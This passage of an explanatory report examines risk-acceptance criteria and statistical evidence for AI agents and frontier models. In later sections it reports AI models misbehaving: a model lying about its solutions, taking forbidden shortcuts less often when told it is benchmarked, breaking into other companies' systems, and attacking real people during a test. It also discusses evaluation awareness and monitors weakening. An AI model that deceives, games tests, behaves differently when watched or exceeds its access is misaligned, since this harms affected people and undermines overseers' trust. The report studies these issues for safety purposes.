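Ten releases raise the risk by about 63%, and the fifteenth takes it to more than double the original level. In deployment A, expected deaths would rise from 20 a year to almost 33 after ten releases, without any release breaking the rule. The same thing can happen between two companies that each use the other's latest model as a baseline, and each company then needs to make only five releases for the risk to rise by 63%.

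Setting the allowance to zero has limited benefit because small increases are hard to detect. A rise from 20 expected deaths to 21 would be too small to distinguish from A's normal variation from year to year.

A fixed baseline prevents this drift. If each release were measured against the original risk, the first would use up the 5% allowance and the second would fail. But a fixed baseline can become too lenient as technology improves. Waymo's injury-crash rate, for example, could rise more than fivefold before it matched that of local human drivers. A better rule would compare each release with the safest one so far and also keep a fixed upper limit, in case small errors in the comparisons add up.

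### A, B and C against a human service

Suppose the agent replaces a service in which people handled the same tasks, and their mistakes also killed 20 users a year. A, B and C all match this baseline in expected deaths, so all three pass a test of being no worse. They fail the German commission's version, which requires a reduction. If the agent joins the human service without taking over any of its work, expected deaths double to 40 a year and none of the three passes either test.

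To compare more than averages, a regulator has to know how the harm from the human service was distributed. The table assumes that the 20 deaths were independent and that all 10 million users faced the same risk.

| Measure | Human service | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Yearly risk to each of B's vulnerable users | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
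| Chance of more than 100 deaths in a year | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.001 |
| Most likely number of deaths in ten years | about 200 | about 200 | about 200 | 0 |

B would then multiply the risk to its 10,000 vulnerable users by 1,000 and remove the risk to everyone else, so it would fail any rule against making an identifiable group worse off. B would pass if the human service was just as dangerous for those 10,000 people, which is quite possible when the harm comes from medicines and the victims are seriously ill. But each vulnerable user would still face a 1 in 500 risk of death every year.

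C is worse than the human service on large accidents, because thousands of people working separately would almost never make the same fatal mistake on the same day. But a regulator who relied on the record would probably judge C the safest of the four, because after ten years it would almost certainly have killed nobody, compared with about 200 deaths under the human service.

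## Capability thresholds and numerical limits for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI rarely state how much risk they will accept. Most instead set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer commits to add safeguards or halt. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. GovAI notes that the companies could define these thresholds by a model's abilities or by estimates of risk.

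### A threshold in use

OpenAI's handling of the GPT-6 Astra model shows how a threshold triggers safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous ability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also minimize the risks during development, even if it plans no release. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

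In August and September 2026, events ran as follows:

1. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools.
2. On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Astra was only part of the reason, because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
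3. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model did meet the threshold. It planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).
4. On 3 September, it released Astra with stronger protections, which it described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

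The threshold placed a real burden on OpenAI, which estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But the phrase "sufficiently minimized" doesn't specify how likely a serious attack would have to be for OpenAI to keep Astra off the market. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

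### Why ability is only a stand-in for risk

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's abilities as a source of risk, not the risk itself. A test score is one input to a risk estimate, which also depends on who might misuse the model, what they would attack and how the attack would lead to harm.

Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a certain model for a serious crime. If 10 million people have access, about 100 of them would do so. If only 1,000 people have access, there is about a 1% chance that any of them would. The model crosses the same capability thresholds in both cases because its abilities are the same.

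Regulators also use training compute as a cruder proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GovAI recommends such compute thresholds only as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, but has to test a model to assess its abilities. Risk estimates are less reliable than either compute or capability measurements.

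Abilities can also be hard to define and assess. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It has since revised the definition twice. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research by AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. If progress was ninefold a year, doubling the pace would make it 81-fold.

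### What three companies call acceptable

Anthropic used to promise to keep risk below a fixed level, although it gave no number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

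Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now publishes a report every three to six months on whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". If the decision relies heavily on marginal risk compared with other companies' models, the chief executive, the board and an oversight trust must all approve it. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

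Weighing risks against benefits is reasonable, but it could allow a large enough benefit to justify any risk. In the terms used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, it is a utility-based criterion without an equity-based limit. The company weighing the risks and benefits also profits if it decides to proceed.

The policy comes closer to setting a limit in its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that its developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This recommendation would cap the increase in the probability of such harm if Anthropic specified how large an increase is significant. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation itself but does not guarantee it.

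Besides the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to satisfy European and Californian law. The risks this second document covers include contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sorts model capabilities into tiers, considers its safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels".

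The British criterion for societal risk also uses an accident of fifty deaths, but it limits the frequency of such an accident to 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI specifies how bad an incident must be to count but sets no maximum frequency.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons, comparing the help a novice gets from its model with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic defines one of its weapons thresholds relative to the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines keep the thresholds from drifting gradually from one release to the next.

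Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels work much like OpenAI's thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) said in February 2025 that developers would need to show that they had "minimised" severe risks "to an acceptable level" before general release. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) said that its assessments included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

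These descriptions of acceptable risk are about events that could harm many people, but none of them gives a maximum probability for such events. They also don't limit average harm or the risk to any one person.

### How outsiders rate the policies

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

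Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions.

The last column below shows what a company could score by adopting the best commitment any of the twelve made on each criterion.

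| Part of risk management | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve most easily on governance, where good examples already exist. On risk analysis and evaluation, a company that adopted the best commitments from every company would still score only 39%.

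The scores measure companies' written promises, not their behaviour, and a company may be more careful than its policy requires. They also involve subjective judgement, and one of the raters, Siméon Campos, led the earlier paper that the benchmark comes from. These are reasons to give little weight to a difference of a few points between companies. They matter less for the finding on risk tolerance, which readers can check by looking for a number in the policies. The ratings predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, which replaced a vague promise of acceptable risk with a weighing of risks and benefits and gave outsiders no firmer limit to check.

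### What the law adds

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI set their own measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. They must define these thresholds in advance, mainly in terms of a model's abilities, and explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for test errors and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

OpenAI's document for the code gives an example of such a margin. The company treats the abilities it finds in a one-time test as a minimum, because better tools or prompts might reveal more. In August, it treated Astra as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. These precautions are sensible, but an outsider can't calculate the size of the margin the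 way one could for a bridge built to carry twice its expected load.

Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has a strong case against a company that has no criteria or ignores its own. It would find it harder to prove that a company's criteria are too lax, because neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum probability of harm.

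California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise little, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable". OpenAI and Anthropic both keep documents written for legal compliance separate from their own safety policies. This lets them set ambitious goals without making them legally binding, though they may separate the documents simply to keep them organized.

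### The case for numerical limits

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI made the first full case for numerical risk limits on frontier AI in 2024. They recommended using a limit mainly to work out where to set capability thresholds. They did not want companies to decide whether to release a model based on a number alone.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a terrorist attack that kills more than 50 people. Suppose also that ten groups a year would seek the model's help and its safeguards would stop 99% of them. If unrestricted help would raise one group's chance of success by u, the added risk is about

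10 × 0.01 × u = 0.1u.

This stays at or below 0.0001 only if u is at most 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point. Without the safeguards, u could be at most 0.00001. The developer would therefore set one threshold at u = 0.00001, where the safeguards become necessary, and another at u = 0.001, where they are no longer enough and it must strengthen them or stop.

A limit of this kind makes decisions more consistent, because a company would see when it was spending far more to prevent one kind of attack than another that is equally likely and deadly. Setting the limit in advance also makes motivated reasoning harder, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model will be tempted to find its risk acceptable.

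The argument from democratic choice is even stronger. People outside a company can't usefully debate whether its "acceptable levels" of risk are too high unless they know what those levels are, such as 1 in 10,000. If the company chose the number by itself, its decisions would be clearer but no more democratic. GovAI considers regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit. Regulators would still have to decide how much weight to give a model's benefits, the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty in all of these.

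### The case against them

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough. If 100 groups in the example sought help instead of ten, and the safeguards stopped only 90% of them, the added risk at u = 0.001 would be 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01, which is 100 times the limit. The number of groups and the share stopped are both guesses, so a calculation based on them can't justify a threshold of exactly 0.001.

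Defenders of numerical limits can reply that a threshold set without a calculation depends on the same guesses, because anyone who thinks a model is safe enough below a certain level of ability has assumed something about how many people would misuse it and how well the safeguards work. Writing these assumptions down lets other people correct them. A developer can also use ranges, and GovAI allows for limits such as a 1–5% chance of a given harm. If even the low end of an estimate is above the limit, uncertainty about the estimate doesn't justify going ahead.

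This reply supports using risk estimates to inform a decision, but a strict rule that bans every model above a limit would need much better estimates. Such a rule would also reward companies for producing low estimates, though an independent audit would reduce that incentive. Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, because a company can choose easy tests or redefine a threshold as its models approach it.

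Comparisons with older industries also need care. American aviation regulators allow at most one failure per billion flight-hours if that failure would prevent the aircraft from continuing safely. But Stelling and colleagues point out that such industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. AI changes quickly, some of its possible harms are irreversible, and a model might conceal its abilities from the people testing it. Aviation therefore shows that a regulator can set and enforce a limit, but the same figure or methods may not work for AI.

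Existing criteria would lead to extremely low limits for the worst outcomes. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. The British limit on the risk to a member of the public would cap the probability of human extinction at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the broadly acceptable level would be 1 in a million a year. Criteria for large accidents are far stricter. For 8 billion deaths, the extended British line of 0.01/n gives a limit of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year, or roughly once in 800 billion years.

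No test could show that an AI model meets that last figure, so it would amount to a ban on any model for which extinction is a credible possibility. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it directly, because a limit that nobody can measure would shift the dispute to whether the possibility is credible. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is more useful because some people estimate the danger to be far higher and can ask developers why they disagree.

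### Combining guarantees with probabilities

Touzet and colleagues propose a way to rely less on estimates. They surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees for events regarded as unacceptable. A deterministic guarantee must hold in every case it covers, however unlikely, much like an almost-sure constraint on cost.

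In one version of the proposal, developers would identify the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. Independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a model. This version would also require a guarantee for the worst outcomes.

Developers train modern AI models rather than designing them part by part, and nobody fully understands the internal workings that result. This means nobody can prove that a model will never take a given action. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

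Some guarantees are possible sooner if they apply to the ordinary software around the model. A pharmacy's ordering system could reject any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the agent requests. OpenAI has taken a related approach since the Hugging Face breach, designing its research network so that a single compromised component doesn't give unauthorised access to the internet. The breach also shows that containment can fail, so regulators would still need to ask how likely a supposed guarantee is to be wrong.

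### Ordinary harm to a single user

Most of these policies and proposals concern catastrophes. Anthropic's policy covers threats such as human extinction or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company addresses other harms through its usage policy and separate research. GovAI limited its 2024 analysis to public safety and security, although it expected the same tools to work for many other harms.

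Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's 2026 document sets a limit on the risk to one user. OpenAI's comes closest, because its loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. That might include an agent stealing one customer's savings. But OpenAI sets no maximum frequency for such conduct, and ordering the wrong medicine by mistake is not one of these crimes.

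Deployments A and B would therefore not meet OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident, even though the risk to B's vulnerable users is far above the British limits. The faulty update in C is easily large enough to meet it, but OpenAI's tiers would apply only if the company treated the update as a loss of control, because it is not a cyberattack, a weapon or a campaign of manipulation.

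The objection that nobody can estimate the risk is much weaker for ordinary harm than for catastrophes. Deaths like those in A and B happen about 20 times a year, often enough for a developer to count them if it can find out about them.

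## What evidence could show that a limit is met

An agent that has never killed anyone may be safe, or it may not have run long enough to cause a death. How strongly a record without deaths supports safety depends on the limit and on what counts as one trial.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

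n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It implies that showing a rate is below a limit takes about (3 ÷ limit) clean trials. The last column below assumes the 10 million users and 2 billion yearly tasks of deployments A, B and C.

| Limit | One trial | Clean trials needed | Time at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of runs over a cost level | One run | 60 | About a second |
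| Average of 10⁻⁸ deaths per task | One task by any user | 300 million | 55 days |
| 10⁻⁴ per user-year for a known group of 10,000 | One member's use for a year | 30,000 | 3 years |
| Accidents with 50 or more deaths at most once in 5,000 years | One year of the whole service | 15,000 | 15,000 years |

Averages are much easier to verify than limits on individual or societal risk, which is partly why developers use them. Every task by every user counts towards the average, but only a group's own members provide evidence about the risk to that group. For large accidents, a year of operation counts as one trial, however many users the service has.

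Even an average limit is hard to show to be met. An agent whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million tasks without a death. At a true rate of 10⁻⁹, the chance is 74%, so an agent's true rate needs to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. Deployment A would almost certainly fail. If it caused 20 deaths in its first 2 billion tasks, the developer could show at 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

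Showing that B exceeds its limit takes much less time. At the limit of 10⁻⁴, an average of one of its vulnerable users would die each year, but the actual average is 20. The chance that none of them dies in three months is below 1%, so anyone who counted deaths in that group separately would soon notice the excess.

C exceeds the British limit for large accidents fivefold, yet it has an even chance of running for almost 700 years without an accident. Testing its average risk would also be misleading. After ten years, C would probably have completed 20 billion tasks without an accident, and the rule of three would put the average below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per task. The true average is 67 times that bound. The rule assumes independent trials, but these tasks all depend on the same updates, so they provide only ten years' evidence about whether an update will be faulty.

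Reasonable practicability requires evidence that a precaution works. Suppose A's developer gave the second check to half its users. If the check halved their risk, there would be about 5 deaths a year among them and 10 among the other users. If it did nothing, the two groups would still differ by five or more deaths in almost one year out of three by chance. The developer would learn more quickly whether the check works by counting wrong orders, which are presumably much more common than deaths.

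### Software that must almost never fail

The same problem arose with aircraft software long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates that such software needs. By the rule of three, showing that software meets a limit of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand.

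Running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates is a valid shortcut only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the same infeasible amount of testing. In experiments, separately written programs had tended to fail on the same inputs.

For AI agents too, multiplying failure rates can understate the risk, because an agent and the model checking it may fail on the same tasks. Suppose tests show that an agent orders a dangerous dose in 1 task out of 10,000, and that a second model overlooks 1 in 10,000 of a standard set of dangerous doses. Multiplying these rates gives 10⁻⁸ and takes far less testing than running 300 million tasks. But if 1% of the agent's dangerous orders come from misleading labels that also cause the second model to miss them, dangerous orders get through at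 a rate of at least 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how far a clean record should raise someone's confidence. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, and the system then runs for a time t without failing, the probability that it survives a further time s is

t ÷ (t + s).

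Ten years without an accident justify only 50% confidence that the next ten will also be accident-free. By the same calculation, it takes about 5,000 accident-free years to bring the chance of an accident in the next year down to 1 in 5,000. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the developer changes the software.

A developer has some evidence before the first trial, such as how carefully its engineers work. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that this evidence helps but thought it could not close such a large gap. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more modest aim. Where failures are too rare to count, assessors break a scenario into steps, place its likelihood within a broad band, such as a factor of ten, and record their assumptions.

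For C, the steps might be a 1 in 10 yearly chance that engineers write a faulty update, a 1 in 10 chance that tests miss it, and a 1 in 50 chance that nobody stops the release in time. Multiplied together, these give a yearly accident risk of 1 in 5,000. Developers can gather evidence about each step much faster than about the whole accident. But the 1 in 50 figure has to apply to faults that the tests have already missed, which are probably the hardest to notice. Touzet and colleagues criticise existing estimates of AI risk for overlooking this kind of dependence between steps. The resulting estimate is useful because outsiders can challenge its reasoning, but it falls well short of demonstrating that the limit is met.

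### Guarantees for every case and for named groups

A limit on the risk to any one person seems to require a separate guarantee for each user. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) studied a closely related problem in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Suppose a program predicts a range for each patient's correct dose, and the range should contain that dose 90% of the time. A technique called conformal prediction can guarantee this on average over all patients, provided that new patients come from the same population as earlier ones.

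A program cannot usefully guarantee 90% for each individual patient without further assumptions. When patients differ in continuous ways, such as weight, no earlier patient is exactly like the next one. Without any assumption about how similar patients compare, the program can meet the guarantee only with ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, one that covers every group making up at least a fraction δ of the population. They proved that no method can do much better than reducing the permitted average error from α to α × δ. This crude method works because a group with a share δ has an error rate of at most the average divided by δ, even if all the errors fall on that group.

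The theorem concerns predictions, but the crude method can also be applied to deaths. The vulnerable users in B make up 0.1% of all users. To guarantee that every group of that size has a risk below 10⁻⁴ a year, without identifying the groups, a developer would have to show that the average risk across all users is below 10⁻⁷ a year. That would take 30 million user-years without a death, or three years with 10 million users. A would fail because it has 20 deaths a year, even though no user in A has a risk above 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

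Naming the groups in advance is much more practical, since the developer can then test each one on its own data. A longer list requires more evidence for each group. To be 95% confident about 100 groups at once, the developer must replace the 3 in the rule of three with ln(100 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 7.6, so each group needs 76,000 clean user-years instead of 30,000. Choosing the groups is also an ethical matter, and any group left off the list gets no guarantee. A developer could pool data from similar users by assuming, for example, that risk changes gradually with age, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption being true.

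### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a request that looks safe after one response may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. Their method works as follows:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour.
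2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores will often follow such a line. Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The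 method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

These are good results for predicting something that never appeared in the test, but most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while going from 1,000 test requests to 2 billion tasks is a two-million-fold increase. A developer who relied on such a forecast would need it to be much more than ten times lower than the limit.

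Step 1 is expensive when p is very small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change by giving each harmful response x the weight

P(x from the original model) ÷ P(x from the altered model).

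If the altered model gives a certain harmful response 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence in the altered model's samples counts as 0.001. This method needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The paper also reports estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 samples are too few to check estimates that small. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

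*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a program that estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's responses. RareTrap keeps the prompts that produced the worst behaviour, searches for similar prompts that produce something worse, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds, the behaviour it reaches has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. In experiments, 200 evaluations could be enough, but the experiments tested for excessive length and repetition, using prompts that the program generated artificially. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

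All three methods measure what a model writes. To turn that into expected deaths, a developer would also have to estimate how often a wrong order reaches a patient and kills them. The methods also test an existing model, so a developer can't use them to estimate the chance that next year's update will be faulty.

### Why test results may not carry over

Real requests may differ from test requests. Suppose 1 real task in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the test, and the agent causes a death in 1 of every 1,000 such tasks. These tasks alone add 10⁻⁷ deaths per task to the average, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁸, and no amount of testing on the other tasks would reveal it. Small differences in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful response at about 1 in a million. When they reworded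 the question without trying to trick the model, the chance rose to 19%.

One way to gather this evidence is to test the new model on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes identifying details from past conversations and has the new model write the next response. The developer can then publish a forecast of how often the model will misbehave and check it after release. Agents that use outside software are the hardest to test this way, because the test may have to recreate the state of that software, such as a pharmacy's stock and a patient's earlier orders. Eshra and colleagues add that the method is less precise when the misbehaviour is very rare.

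Errors in the cost model are another problem, since people can't read hundreds of millions of responses. If a learned cost model detects only a fraction s of harmful responses, a clean record of n trials shows only that

p ≤ 3 ÷ (n × s).

A cost model that misses half the harm therefore doubles the number of trials needed. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, a clean record provides no evidence about that kind. False alarms are also a problem, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 2 million of them a year in deployment A, compared with 20 real deaths.

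Training can make the errors worse by steering the agent towards responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model did, though mostly on other prompts. A high-confidence test such as HC-RLHF doesn't solve this, because its guarantee applies to the cost model's scores. Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes first suspecting that a grading program had wrongly flagged Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model for cheating, then finding that the model had lied about its solutions.

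Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) calls the ability to notice this evaluation awareness. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced this to 7%. For the previous version, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but a fivefold difference would invalidate many safety estimates.

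*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside its models and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Anthropic models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

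A model can also behave worse because it believes a situation is a test. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model may have known that someone was checking.

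### Monitoring after release

Monitoring an agent in use avoids some of these problems because the requests are real and numerous enough to estimate an average within weeks. Monitoring can also prevent harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitors can detect mistakes or unauthorised actions and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

A gradual release makes monitoring much more useful against an accident like C's. Suppose the faulty update causes a death in 1 task out of 100,000, and the developer first gives it to 1% of users. Those users delegate about 55,000 tasks a day, so someone dies about every two days. If the developer noticed within two weeks, the update would kill about eight people instead of 20,000. A gradual release wouldn't help with a fault that stays hidden until a later event triggers it for everyone at once.

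The developer also has to find out about the deaths. When a seriously ill person dies after taking the wrong medicine, the family may blame the illness. If A's developer heard of only one death in ten, it would see about two a year. If it treated those two as the full count, it would calculate a 95% upper bound of 6.3 deaths a year, although the true average is 20. To detect B, the developer would also need to know which users are vulnerable, which means collecting medical data or getting someone else to do the comparison.

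Even complete records can't show that a limit is met if the search misses the relevant ones. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents of similar severity. These were mostly records of tests and training. Searching customers' conversations would also raise privacy problems.

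Monitoring may also become less reliable. Developers often have one AI model read another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A developer that relies on a monitor therefore has to keep testing it, for example by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches.

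## Which criteria suit an agent shared by many users

Regulators wrote their criteria for power stations, chemical plants and roads. An agent with millions of users differs from these in ways that affect which criteria suit it.

### Small groups among very many users

A small percentage of an agent's users can be many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder, a technology news site, applied these rates to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially. They count people who may be vulnerable, whether or not ChatGPT has harmed them.

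The same document estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model responded badly to all of these messages, it would fail hundreds of thousands of people, but its average performance across all messages would hardly change.

Averages can also hide heavy use. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but just under 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If a risk grows with time spent, those teenagers face far more of it than a teenager with average use.

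Some outside assessors already judge the risk to one group of users separately. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, after testers tried more than 4,000 prompts. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. The testers' parent organisation answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to be active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if every link was active, the accounts all depended on one alert system, so the failures may have had a single cause.

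### Faults shared by every copy

When every copy of an agent runs the same policy, harm on one task makes harm on another more likely. If n tasks each have a probability p of causing a death, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the total number of deaths N is

Var(N) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The correlation ρ is zero in deployment A and about 10⁻⁵ in deployment C. The correlation in C is too weak to detect by comparing pairs of tasks, but over 2 billion tasks it multiplies the variance by about 20,000.

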